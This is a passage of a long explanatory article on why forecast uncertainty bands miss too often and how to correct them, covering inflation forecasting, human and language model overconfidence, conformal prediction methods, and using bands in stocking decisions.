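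A change that is already in the past data can instead make bands too wide. One of the simulated series in *Foundation or Formula?* contained such a change, and the classical methods treated it as ordinary variation. Their 80% bands covered at least 96.6% of outcomes. TimesFM-3's bands were about half as wide, covered 83% to 89%, and had the best interval scores. The same method can therefore produce bands that are too narrow when a change arrives and too wide for a long time afterwards.

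### Inflation in 2021 and 2022

Central banks had this problem when inflation surged after the pandemic. UK inflation peaked at 11.1% in late 2022, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts of mid-2021, according to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026). Since 1997 the Bank had shown its inflation forecasts as fan charts, in which shading around a central path marks the range that should contain 90% of outcomes. A symmetric band drawn in mid-2021 would have needed to be more than 16 percentage points wide to include the peak.

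The recent record gave forecasters no reason to draw a band that wide. The table gives the Bank's root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size, before and after the pandemic. The last column is a calculation from those rounded figures. It assumes that errors are normally distributed and centred on the forecast, and that the forecaster based a 90% band on the earlier errors alone.

| Horizon | Typical error, 2015–19 | Typical error, 2022–25 | Coverage of the earlier band in the later period |
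|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.6 points | 3.7 points | 21% |
| Two years | 0.6 points | 4.9 points | 16% |
| Three years | 0.5 points | 4.8 points | 14% |

The Bank based its fan charts on both past errors and judgement, so they differ from the bands in this calculation. But a longer history might have helped more than a better formula. The Economics Observatory points out that UK inflation rose above any earlier rate this century, yet stayed far below the 25% of the 1970s. A model estimated only on data since 2000 would have had no such episode in its sample.

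At horizons of one to three years, outside forecasters' errors were equal to those of the Bank of England's central forecasts or up to 10% larger. Bank staff attribute around half of the peak error to later rises in energy prices, and most of the rest to other global factors. In his speech *Central reservations*, Taylor adds that other central banks have reached similar findings.

Shocks explain less of the Bank of England's errors after 2022, when its medium-term inflation forecasts were repeatedly too low. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?*, argue that the Bank also reacted too slowly. One-step-ahead errors that keep the same sign and keep growing are evidence of a new trend, and the paper shows that a forecaster could have used them to estimate it.

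The misses went in both directions. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) reports that one quarter ahead, the Bank expected inflation of 13.1% at the end of 2022, but it was 10.76%. The government had meanwhile capped household energy bills, which probably explains much of the error.

Forecasters in the United States did little better in 2021. Annualized monthly inflation averaged 6.93% that year, and *Who Saw It Coming?* (2026) found that no survey or institution had forecast a rate close to that. Most began raising their forecasts only in the second half of the year, when the surge was well under way.

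*Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (Grob, Daniele and Ziegel, 2026) builds a range of models of euro-area inflation and tests the calibration of their forecast distributions month by month. Bayesian vector autoregressions, which model many economic series together, tended to be overconfident and clearly failed during the inflation surge. A no-change forecast and models based only on past inflation were generally satisfactory. This may be partly because the vector autoregressions have many more quantities to estimate.

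Grob and colleagues' test works like a bet against the forecaster. Suppose a sceptic stakes £1 that one-step-ahead 90% bands are too narrow. Each miss triples the money, and each hit multiplies it by 7/9. If the bands are calibrated, the bet breaks even on average, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 7/9 = 1. The chance that the money reaches £20 is then at most 5%, however long the sceptic keeps betting. Three misses at the start would bring it to £27. Grob and colleagues use a version based on PIT values, with adjustments for longer horizons, and find failures during structural breaks that tests of the whole record often don't detect.

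The evidence on the Bank's fan charts is mixed. Grob and colleagues cite two assessments from 2004 that found systematic miscalibration and one from 2005 that was more favourable. In *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK*, Aikman, Bidder and colleagues (2025) judged the inflation fans relatively well calibrated and the fans for economic growth less so. But a band can be well calibrated on average and still miss every quarter of the surge, because eight consecutive quarterly misses are only 7% of a 28-year record, and a 90% band allows 10%.

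### The Bernanke review

In July 2023 the Bank commissioned Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His April 2024 report made 12 recommendations. According to MNI's *Bernanke Review Tells BOE To Shift To Scenario Analysis*, he wrote that the fan charts had "weak conceptual foundations", received little public attention and "should be eliminated". He wanted the Bank to give less emphasis to its central forecast and to publish alternative scenarios regularly.

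The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 recommendations. Its published forecasts used to represent the Monetary Policy Committee's "best collective judgement". They are now projections that a majority of the committee accepts as reasonable baselines, and the Bank supplements them with more analysis of risks and alternative policy paths. Staff have also improved how the main model treats energy. The February *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2026) follows its central projection with a section on risks and sensitivities.

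Economists had mixed feelings about replacing the Bank of England's fan chart with scenarios, according to King's College London's *A new e-book collects leading economists' reactions to the Bernanke Review*. Scenarios can explain what might go wrong, which a fan chart can't. But unless the Bank attaches probabilities to them, nobody can say how often the outcome should fall within their range. The Bank's new evaluation tests point forecasts for accuracy, bias and efficient use of information, but it doesn't test coverage.

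### How people set ranges

People who set ranges by judgement usually make them too narrow, and the error can be much larger than in the statistical examples above. The classic study is *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982) by Alpert and Raiffa. They asked Harvard business students to estimate several quantiles for figures found in an almanac. Of 1,000 true values, 426 fell outside the students' 98% bands, when only about 20 should have. The 50% bands contained about a third of the true values.

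The two figures together suggest that the students underestimated their overall uncertainty and were especially bad at imagining extreme values. With normal errors, a 50% band that covers a third of outcomes is 63% as wide as it should be. If all their bands had been too narrow by the same factor, the 98% bands would still have covered 86% of outcomes, but they covered only 57%. Feedback cut the share of outcomes outside the 98% bands by nearly half, to about ten times the stated 2%.

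Soll and Klayman looked for the cause in *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004) by asking people for ranges on questions such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight. Some undercoverage came from people varying the width haphazardly from question to question, but the main reason was that the ranges were systematically too narrow, in some cases only 40% as wide as they needed to be. An 80% band that narrow would cover only 39% of outcomes if errors were normal. People were much less overconfident when choosing between two possible answers. The wording of the request also made a large difference, and asking for the two limits in separate questions produced better ranges than asking for the whole range at once.

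Professionals also make their bands too narrow when forecasting in their own field. For *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey collected more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns from US financial executives over ten years. The executives gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. These 80% bands contained the actual return only 36% of the time. When markets were uncertain, the executives lowered their lower limits, but not by enough, and coverage was worst in those periods.

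The record is less conclusive than the number of forecasts suggests. All the executives in each survey were forecasting the same return, and the one-year horizons overlap, so ten years of surveys provide only about ten independent outcomes. Chance is still a poor explanation, because if ten independent 80% bands are calibrated, the probability that four or fewer contain the outcome is below 1%.

A later study, *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (2020) by Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, extended the data to 14,800 forecasts over 12 years and followed executives who took part repeatedly. Their central forecasts were unbiased, but their bands were too narrow. After a return fell outside their band, the executives gave considerably wider bands the next time. But they had started out so confident that they didn't widen them enough.

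### Why a narrow range persuades

Yaniv and Foster's explanation is that people give ranges to inform others, so they try to be useful as well as right. In their account, described in the first section, forecasters are rewarded immediately for precision and later for accuracy. In *Graininess of Judgment under Uncertainty* (1995), they studied how people judge the estimates they receive. One question asked judges to compare two estimates of US federal spending on education, $18–20 billion and $20–40 billion. Most preferred the first, although they knew that the actual figure was $22.5 billion and only the second range contained it.

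Yaniv and Foster described such preferences with a score in which lower is better:

|truth − midpoint| ÷ width + α × ln(width).

The first part measures the error relative to the claimed precision, and α is how much the listener values precision. The narrow estimate is off by 3.5 with a width of 2, so it scores 1.75 + 0.69α. The wide one is off by 7.5 with a width of 20, so it scores 0.375 + 3.00α. The narrow estimate has the lower, better score if α is above about 0.6. If the truth had been $30 billion, the narrow estimate would have been further off, and α would have had to be almost 2.4 for it to score better.

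Under this formula, if errors are normal with standard deviation σ, a forecaster pleases these listeners most with a band of width 0.80σ/α. That band covers 49% of outcomes at α = 0.6 and 31% at α = 1. The score doesn't depend on the stated probability, so the forecaster would give the same range whether the listener had asked for 80% or 98%. The wish to please listeners can't fully explain overconfidence, since the students and executives had explicit instructions about probability, but it predicts roughly the hit rates observed.

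Later experiments found that listeners do not simply dislike uncertainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Gaertig and Simmons ran eleven studies in which people received advice about uncertain events. Participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave ranges or numerical probabilities. When they had to choose, they were more likely to pick the adviser who gave uncertain advice. These participants mostly compared a range or probability with a definite prediction, while Yaniv and Foster's judges compared two ranges. A forecaster can probably give a range without losing credibility, but listeners may still prefer someone who gives a narrower one.

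Expertise makes narrow ranges harder to judge. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates: What Does Expertise Buy You?* (2008), McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology (IT) professionals and university students for 90% ranges about the IT industry and the university. People's ranges on their own subject were closer to the truth but also narrower. The two effects offset each other, so experts and novices had about the same hit rate. Yet both groups expected the experts to be much less overconfident.

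A reader who picks the narrowest of several bands tends to pick the forecaster who has most underestimated the uncertainty. Suppose five forecasters are equally well informed, and their estimates of the size of their own errors scatter around the true size by about 30%. The narrowest of their 90% bands will typically cover only about 75% of outcomes, even though the five are not overconfident as a group.

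### Language models

Several studies have found that language models, which learn from human writing, also give bands that are too narrow. In QuantSightBench, Qin and Andriushchenko tested GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-4.7 and a version of Kimi. They asked 1,000 questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models' training data ended. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 earlier news articles before giving a 90% band.

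Coverage ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 1,000 independent questions, the standard error for a calibrated model is about one percentage point, so chance is very unlikely to explain coverage this low. The interval score ranks the models differently.

Most models' bands covered more than 80% of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of answers above 100,000, and several models covered less than half of those large answers. Sorting by outcome can make even perfect forecasts look worse, as with the COVID-19 phases, but the effect is probably small here because most questions make the rough size of the answer clear. A fairer comparison sorts questions by how many rounds of searching the model chose to do. Coverage fell from about 86% after one round to 65% after five. The models searched longer on harder questions and generally gave wider bands when their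 estimates were further off, but they didn't widen the bands enough.

When Qin and Andriushchenko asked three of the models for 80%, 90% and 95% bands, the bands grew wider at the higher levels, but the gap between stated and actual coverage grew too. Shrinking every band by the same proportion wouldn't explain the growing gap. If a model made all its bands 60% as wide as normally distributed errors require, coverage would fall short by 24 points at the 80% level but only 19 at the 95% level.

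*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) suggests an explanation that fits better: models behave as if they sampled from only part of the distribution they have inferred, leaving out the tails. If a model samples only the central two-thirds, every band covers two-thirds of what it should, so a 50% band covers 33% of outcomes and a 99% band covers 66%. The shortfall therefore grows with the stated level. In the paper's tests, the models' 99% bands covered 65% of outcomes on average. The Harvard students' results are fairly close to this pattern, with 50% bands covering about a third of outcomes and 98% bands covering 57%.

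Four later studies used different tasks:

- *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the prevalence of health conditions. More reasoning effort gave no consistent benefit.
- *Argo-Bench* (2026) had AI agents forecast data series as part of a larger test of business data work.
- Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *ForecastBench-Sim*, gave 24 models a report on a strategy game at turn 60 and asked for quantiles up to turn 210. They then replayed each game 1,000 times to find the actual distribution.
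- Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the published plans of economic experiments and asked them to predict the results.

The last column of the table gives estimates of how wide the bands were compared with how wide they needed to be, assuming the errors were normally distributed and centred on the forecast.

| Study | Stated probability | Actual coverage | Width as a share of what was needed |
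|---|---|---|---|
| Qin and Andriushchenko | 90% | 61.5–79.1% | 53–76% |
| Epstein and colleagues | 99% | 65% on average | 36% |
| *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* | 95% | 9–44% | 6–30% |
| *Argo-Bench* | 80% | 43.8% and 48.2% on two sets of series | 45% and 50% |
| Lee and colleagues | 90% | 22–77% | 17–73% |
| Vivalt | 80% | 65.3–82.9% | 73–107% |

Vivalt's result differs from the others. For five of the six models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the 80% bands contained the actual result between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. Only GPT-5.1's coverage, at 65.3%, was clearly too low. Errors also tended to be larger where the bands were wider. Each model's coverage was measured on at most 36 papers, and GPT-6 Astra's on 21, so the comparison could have missed a moderate shortfall in coverage.

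Newer models may explain part of the difference, but the task must explain some of it too, because Claude Opus 4.6 was among the five models and its 90% bands covered only 73.6% of outcomes in QuantSightBench. A research plan describes the experiment in detail and often gives the intended sample size, which lets a model work out much of the random error. News questions seldom include comparable information.

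The game forecasts erred mainly by setting their upper quantiles too low. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75% quantiles 56% of the time on average, instead of the expected 25%. Lee and colleagues found the same fault in forecasts of historical US measles cases, where outcomes exceeded that quantile 82% of the time at 20 weeks. Civilisations and epidemics can both grow rapidly, and the models underestimated how far. The researchers note that such bands may be in the wrong place as well as too narrow, so widening them equally on both sides would be inefficient. The researchers also ran the models at the lowest reasoning setting available, which may have hurt the results.

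The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models avoid this fault. In the simulated worlds of *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse on quantities at long horizons, because they underestimated the upper tail. In the later study by Lee and colleagues, more capable models did better on quantities at every horizon of the strategy game. That study probably deserves more weight because it scored forecasts against 1,000 replays of each game. Even so, none of its 24 models beat a simple baseline that added the average change in other games to the current value.

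Some scores could also encourage narrow bands. *Argo-Bench* examined a common skill score that compares a forecaster's weighted interval score with that of a reference forecast and counts anything worse than the reference as zero. Once a forecast misses badly enough to score zero, a larger miss can't lower the score, so narrowing the band carries little risk. Assuming the agents believed their own forecasts, reporting narrower bands would have improved their expected skill score on 71.9% of the series. Under the grade that the benchmark actually uses, reporting their real beliefs was best on 96.7%. That grade therefore gives the agents little reason to narrow their bands, yet their 80% bands still covered less than half of the outcomes.

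## Correcting a band that misses too often

A forecast band can miss too often because it is too narrow or because it is in the wrong place. Widening the band will raise coverage in both cases, but a band that only needs to move will end up wider than necessary. The forecaster should therefore find out which fault the band has before changing its width.

### Misplaced or narrow

Suppose outcomes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A forecaster issues a 90% band of the correct width, ±1.645, but centres it one standard deviation too high, so it covers only about 74% of outcomes. A band of ±1.118 that is correctly centred but too narrow has the same coverage. The last column of the table gives the expected interval score, where lower is better.

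| Band | Width | Coverage | Misses below | Misses above | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.29 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 4.13 |
| Too narrow | 2.24 | 74% | 13% | 13% | 4.88 |
| Misplaced | 3.29 | 74% | 26% | 0.4% | 6.45 |
| Misplaced, then widened | 4.57 | 90% | 10% | 0.05% | 5.51 |

The misplaced band must be 39% wider to reach 90% coverage, and even then nearly all its misses fall on one side. Moving its centre down by one standard deviation instead restores 90% coverage without widening the band and gives a better score.

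The average past error shows how far to move the band's centre. With 20 independent errors, this average has a standard error of 0.22 standard deviations of the errors, so a shift of one standard deviation would be obvious but a shift of 0.2 would not. If the band was already correct, recentring it on this average does little harm, lowering its coverage from 90% to about 89%.

Recentring the band works only if the errors keep the same sign, as the Bank of England's medium-term inflation errors did after 2022. If forecasts are too high in some periods and too low in others, the average error may be close to zero, and no single shift will help. The forecaster then has to learn what predicts the direction of the error, or accept a wider band.

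### Split conformal prediction

If the band is too narrow, the next step is to work out how much wider it should be. Split conformal prediction does this using past errors, without assuming that they follow a normal distribution or any other:

1. Fit the forecasting model on one part of the past data and hold out the rest.
2. Forecast each held-out outcome and record the size of the error, ignoring its sign.
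3. Sort these n errors from smallest to largest.
4. Take the error at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the stated probability of a miss.
5. Add this error to each new forecast to get the upper limit, and subtract it to get the lower one.

With 19 errors and a 90% target, the rank is 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the two largest errors for an inflation forecast are 1.4 and 2.3 percentage points, the 18th smallest is 1.4. A forecast of 3% then gets a band from 1.6% to 4.4%.

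The method requires the new error to be exchangeable with the old ones, in the sense explained earlier for scenarios. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than the 18th smallest old error. This holds even for a poor model, which makes larger errors and so gets a wider band.

With eight errors, the rank is 9 × 0.9 = 8.1, which rounds up to 9, but there is no ninth error. Using the largest of the eight would guarantee coverage of only 8/9, or 89%, so no finite band can guarantee 90%. Nine errors are just enough, but the band then depends entirely on the largest one.

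The forecaster can also correct the two limits separately, allowing a 5% chance of a miss on each side. This method keeps the sign of each error, so it moves a misplaced band as well as changing its width. It requires at least 19 errors, which is also the number of random scenarios needed for their range to cover 90%.

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes a version that ranks distances from the band instead of errors, for forecasters who already issue bands of varying width. A distance is positive if the outcome fell outside the band and negative if it fell inside. If the distance at the required rank is 0.3, the forecaster moves both limits outwards by 0.3. If that distance is negative, the band was too wide, and the forecaster moves both limits inwards.

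The guarantee holds only on average over the sets of past errors the forecaster might have had. Even with 100 independent errors, the band's true coverage varies around 90% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points.

Small departures from the rank rule can greatly reduce coverage when a band is based on few past errors. *pyconformal* (Manokhin, 2026) tested 13 software packages and found about thirty faults, although the main libraries' basic split conformal routines were correct. Two forecasting libraries, statsforecast and mlforecast, calculate each band from only two past errors by default. The larger of two errors covers a new one only two-thirds of the time, and these libraries use the ordinary 90th percentile of the two, which is slightly smaller than the larger error. Their "90%" bands covered 63–65% of simulated outcomes, and the software gave no warning.

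### What better coverage costs in width

Manokhin, who wrote a competing package, also compared bands on three real series of daily births in the United States, daily flow of the Saugeen River, and hourly electricity demand in Victoria, Australia. All the methods used the same point forecasts, so only the bands differed. The split conformal method used every error known at the time of each forecast. Widths are medians in each series' units.

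| Series | Two past errors | Ten past errors | Split conformal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births: coverage | 61.1% | 80.8% | 91.0% |
| Births: width | 518 | 890 | 1,234 |
| River flow: coverage | 66.0% | 79.2% | 91.3% |
| River flow: width | 10.7 | 29.0 | 74.8 |
| Electricity: coverage | 64.7% | 82.4% | 90.8% |
| Electricity: width | 1,015 | 1,839 | 2,393 |

For births and electricity, moving from ten errors to the full rule raised coverage by 8 to 10 percentage points and made the typical band 30–39% wider. For the river, the same change raised coverage by 12 points and made the typical band about 2.6 times as wide. If the river's errors were normally distributed, a 12-point gain would require a band only about 36% wider, so the largest errors were probably far larger than a normal distribution would produce.

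Methods that reach 90% coverage can produce bands of very different widths. Another method in the comparison, a simplified version of AcMCP, also covered about 90% of outcomes in all three series, but its typical bands were 1.6 to 3.1 times as wide as the split conformal ones. AcMCP itself does much better in a comparison described below.

### Average coverage and difficult cases

Even when the errors are exchangeable, split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over all cases. A simple version adds the same width to every band, so it can't correct a forecaster who fails to recognise the difficult cases.

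In *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts*, Agrawal and O'Sullivan (2026) found this in forecasts of hourly electricity prices in Great Britain in 2025. They corrected a neural network's bands in two ways, one using a fixed set of errors from the second half of 2024 and the other using errors from the most recent 60 days. Widths and interval scores are in pounds per megawatt-hour.

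| Bands | Coverage of 80% bands | Coverage of 90% bands | Width of 90% bands | Score of 90% bands | Hours above £200 covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 77.8% | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 | 6 of 52 |
| Fixed errors | 84.8% | 91.2% | 34.3 | 51.3 | 6 of 52 |
| Recent errors | 80.1% | 90.0% | 34.1 | 51.7 | 10 of 52 |

The correction based on recent errors brought coverage almost exactly to the stated level for both bands. But it made the 90% bands wider and their score slightly worse, and they still missed most of the price spikes. At each level, it moved every hour's lower limit by one amount and every hour's upper limit by another, whether or not a spike was likely.

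Selecting hours by their outcome lowers any forecaster's coverage, but a combination of this network and two other models still covered 34 of the 52 hours. Its bands averaged 32.8 wide, almost the same as the uncorrected ones, and scored 44.1. One of the added models builds its forecasts from past prices, including spikes. Better information about when spikes occur therefore helped much more than widening the bands.

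Ideally, a band would have 90% coverage in every individual case. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. It shows that for cases described by continuous measurements, any band with such a guarantee must have infinite expected width, even when the data happen to be simple.

### When the world changes

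The ranking argument fails if the new errors come from a different distribution than the old ones. The old errors may then be a poor guide to how wide the band needs to be, as the Bank of England's pre-pandemic inflation errors were.

Schweizer and colleagues tested this with an artificial series. They trained and calibrated neural networks on a smooth wave, then added two new oscillations to the test data. A band of constant width, set from errors made before the change, covered too few outcomes. Bands that widened where the network's predictions became more variable did better. This worked for only one of the two types of network, because the other showed no extra uncertainty when the series changed.

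Recalibrating a band's width doesn't fix a model that no longer describes the series. On real pedestrian counts that included the COVID-19 period, the forecasters updated their errors after every outcome, but their central forecasts couldn't follow the change. Coverage varied widely between methods, and the scores were among the worst in the study.

### Adaptive methods

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced, widens the band after a miss and narrows it after a hit. The forecaster keeps a working miss probability, a, which starts at 10% for a 90% band. After each outcome, the forecaster updates it:

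new a = old a + γ × (0.1 − miss),

where "miss" is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. The next band uses the past error that leaves a share a of the errors above it. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005, so a miss lowers a by 0.45 percentage points and a hit raises it by 0.05. It takes nine hits to cancel one miss, so a stays steady only if one outcome in ten is a miss.

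They tried this on the daily volatility of 12 stocks and measured coverage over moving windows of 500 trading days. The adaptive bands performed well for all 12. For the four stocks they show in detail, chosen because the fixed version clearly failed, adaptive coverage varied no more than it would if misses were independent. The fixed version failed badly for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. But a 500-day window can hide a bad month, because twenty misses in a row would lower its coverage by less than four points.

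Gibbs and Candès prove that long-run coverage approaches 90% however the data change. With their settings, the miss rate after T forecasts differs from 10% by at most 181/T. After 250 forecasts, this limit is 72 percentage points, so the miss rate could still be as high as 82%. The limit falls to 10 points after 1,810 forecasts, which is about seven years of trading days or 151 years of monthly data. Actual coverage usually gets close to 90% much sooner, but the guarantee is of little use to someone with a short record.

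The correction can also arrive too late. With γ = 0.005, a forecaster aiming for 90% coverage needs about 11 misses in a row before switching to the 95% band. An inflation surge that lasts eight quarters would be over by then. Average coverage can still come out right because extra hits later offset the misses, just as hits in calm periods offset those in turbulent ones in an earlier example.

A larger γ speeds up the response but makes the width unstable. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row push a from 10% to −3.5%. A negative a makes the band infinite, so the next seven forecasts would all have infinite bands before a returned to zero.

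The guarantee depends on infinite bands, even though they look like an error. Manokhin found that the MAPIE library keeps *a* between 0 and 1, so a miss near the boundary has less effect than it should. On three drifting series, its bands missed 14%, 20% and 33% of outcomes, although the theorem allows at most 10.6%. They missed 10.1% on stable data, so a test on such data would not have exposed the fault.

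Long-run coverage is also easy to achieve without forecasting anything, using much the same trick as Pinson and Tastu's random forecaster. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) describes such a rule. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes a similar one as a baseline and calls its output "practically useless".

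Researchers have tried to shorten the delay. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a version designed to keep coverage near the target over any local stretch of time. Jun and Ohn (2025), in *Online Conformal Inference with Retrospective Adjustment for Faster Adaptation to Distribution Shift*, attribute part of the delay to the stored errors, most of which come from forecasts made before the model had adapted to the change. Their method recalculates those errors with the updated model. It kept coverage close to the target with bands up to about 30% narrower than those from existing methods, but it works only with models that allow quick recalculation.

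A reader can check for delays by computing coverage over a moving window as well as over the whole record. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) uses windows of 100 outcomes and measures how far coverage in each typically is from the target. Some variation is normal, since coverage in a window that size has a standard error of 3 percentage points even when outcomes are independent.

### The narrowest band and the best score

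Wang and Girolimetto (2026), in *conformalForecast*, compared five conformal methods on Australian electricity prices. The market operator publishes price forecasts for the next hour without bands. The researchers added 90% bands at four horizons, from 15 to 60 minutes, using data from April 2026. Every method used the same point forecasts and corrected the upper and lower limits separately. The table gives the results for New South Wales over all four horizons, with widths and scores in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

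| Method | How it sets the width | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | Ranks past errors | 90.5% | 53.0 | 89.1 |
| Weighted split conformal | Gives recent errors more weight | 90.5% | 59.4 | 96.6 |
| Adaptive conformal | Changes the working miss probability | 89.9% | 55.9 | 94.7 |
| PID control | Adjusts the width directly after hits and misses | 89.0% | 52.8 | 94.5 |
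| AcMCP | Also models how errors at different horizons are related | 88.9% | 47.2 | 90.2 |

AcMCP had the narrowest bands on average, 11% narrower than those of split conformal prediction, but split conformal prediction had the best score. Compared with split conformal prediction, AcMCP's narrower bands improved its score by 5.8 points, but its larger penalty for misses worsened it by 6.9 points. The average miss was about 19 dollars outside the band for both methods, so the penalty was larger mainly because AcMCP missed more often, 11.1% of the time instead of 9.5%.

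The two scores differ by only about 1%, and one month of closely related prices isn't enough to show that split conformal prediction is generally better. AcMCP had the narrowest average bands in all five regions in the study and the best score in three. At the 15-minute horizon in New South Wales, the PID method had the narrowest bands and the best score, but at 60 minutes it had the widest bands and the worst score. Narrow bands were therefore often better in this study, but readers needed the scores to know when.

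Coverage would have been an even worse guide. The adaptive method came closest to 90% in all five regions, but in four of them it issued at least one infinite band, which made its average width and score there infinite. Its median widths were similar to those of the other methods. Wang and Girolimetto left the infinite values in the results so that readers would see them.

### Widening everything after one shock

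One large miss can lead a forecaster to make every future band too wide. Suppose a record contains 50 errors with a standard deviation of 1, and the next error is 10. Adding it raises the estimated standard deviation to about 1.7. A 90% band based on that estimate is 71% wider than before and covers more than 99% of ordinary outcomes.

The rank rule reacts much less because it uses only the order of the errors. One extra error, however large, moves the chosen rank from 46th of 50 to 47th of 51. With normally distributed errors, this typically makes the band about 6% wider.

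How long the band should stay wide depends on whether the shock will last. Economists often use models in which the typical size of errors changes over time. *BVARs and Stochastic Volatility* (2023) explains that such models usually treat these changes as highly persistent, which suits a lasting rise in uncertainty but not a brief disruption like the one the COVID-19 pandemic caused in many series. It recommends adding a separate component for rare spikes. A forecaster can seldom tell from a single error whether a shock will last, so a temporary widening that later outcomes can reverse is safer than a permanent one.

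Widening every band by the same factor can help some series and hurt others. In *Don't Learn the Shape* (2026), one forecasting method's 90% bands covered 78% of outcomes for road traffic, 91% for monthly tourism and 99.6% for exchange rates. Any factor large enough to fix the traffic bands would further widen the exchange-rate bands, which are already too wide.

### Tuning on the test data

If a forecaster tries several widths on past outcomes and chooses the one that gives 90% coverage, the choice guarantees that coverage, so it isn't evidence that the correction works. Suppose the forecaster picks the narrowest band that contains 18 of 20 past outcomes, or 90%. By the ranking argument, that band will cover only 18/21, or 86%, of new outcomes on average. Under the conformal rule, the forecaster would have used the 19th smallest error to set the width, and the band would cover 19/21, or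 90.5%, on average.

*TEMPER* (2026) presents a neural forecasting model whose original 90% bands covered only 13 of 24 held-out outcomes. The researchers tried several corrections on those same 24 outcomes.

| Correction | Outcomes covered | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 29.47 |
| Split conformal scaling | 95.8% | 18.41 |
| Double the width | 91.7% | 15.07 |

The original bands clearly needed widening, and doubling their width looks best in this table. But a forecaster who chose that factor from the table could not also quote 91.7% as its expected coverage, because the same outcomes would be used to choose the factor and to test it. Even if the 24 outcomes were independent, the standard error of that coverage would be 6 points. The conformal correction was based on earlier forecasts, so its result is a fairer test, although its score was worse here. There were so few earlier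 errors to rank that the correction had to be set to one of the largest, which made the bands wide.

The remedy is to use three separate periods, in order: one to fit the model, one to choose the correction and one to test it. Schweizer and colleagues suggest discarding methods with inadequate coverage and choosing the remaining method with the lowest score. They allow for chance, so a 90% band tested on 100 outcomes can pass with coverage of about 85%. The winner among many candidates probably owes some of its result to luck, so its coverage should be checked again on later outcomes.

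Choosing between bands case by case causes a similar loss of coverage. Manokhin tested a package, conformal-tights, that calculates two bands for each outcome and returns the narrower one. On five datasets, the two sets of bands covered 90.6% and 91.3% of outcomes on their own, but the narrower of each pair covered only 87.2%. The package still had better interval scores than two standard conformal methods on four of the datasets. Its bands may therefore be useful, but calling them 90% bands overstates their coverage.

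### Bands that cannot fail

A forecaster who widens the band after every miss and never narrows it will eventually have almost no misses. Suppose a correct 90% band grows by 10% each time it misses. If outcomes are independent and normally distributed, the fifth miss comes after about 143 forecasts on average. By then the band is 61% wider than it should be and covers 99.2% of outcomes, so misses are rare and the record looks excellent. Adaptive conformal inference avoids this excess width by narrowing the band slightly after each hit.

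Widening a band too much raises its coverage but worsens its interval score. Forecasters can detect this by comparing scores before and after the correction, on outcomes they did not use to choose the correction.

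## Using a band in a decision

The interval score penalises halving the width of a 90% band almost as much as doubling it. In a decision, one of these errors can do much more harm than the other, depending on what the user loses when the outcome is higher or lower than planned.

### The stocking rule

Suppose a shop has to order stock before it knows the demand. Each unit of demand it can't meet has a shortage cost, s, such as the lost profit. Each unit left over has a surplus cost, c. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a newspaper seller who must decide how many copies to buy each morning.

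If the shop has ordered x units and is considering one more, the extra unit will go unsold with probability F(x), the probability that demand is x or less. This would cost c. Otherwise the unit will sell and save s. The shop should therefore keep adding units as long as

s × (1 − F(x)) > c × F(x).

The two sides are equal when F(x) = s/(s + c), so the best order is the quantile of demand at that level. *Notes on the Newsvendor Model* derives the same rule by setting the derivative of the expected cost to zero. The second derivative is never negative, so this order gives the lowest expected cost.

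In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a shop buys Christmas ornaments for $55 each and sells them for $80, or for $40 after Christmas. A missed sale costs $25 and an unsold ornament costs $15, so the quantile of demand to order at is 25/40, or 62.5%. The shop has a 55% chance of selling a seventh ornament and a 25% chance of selling an eighth. On average, the seventh adds $7 to profit and the eighth loses $5, so the shop should order seven.

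### Three planners

Suppose demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. Three planners know the mean but believe the standard deviation is 10, 20 and 40, respectively. Their 90% bands are half the correct width, the correct width, and twice the correct width.

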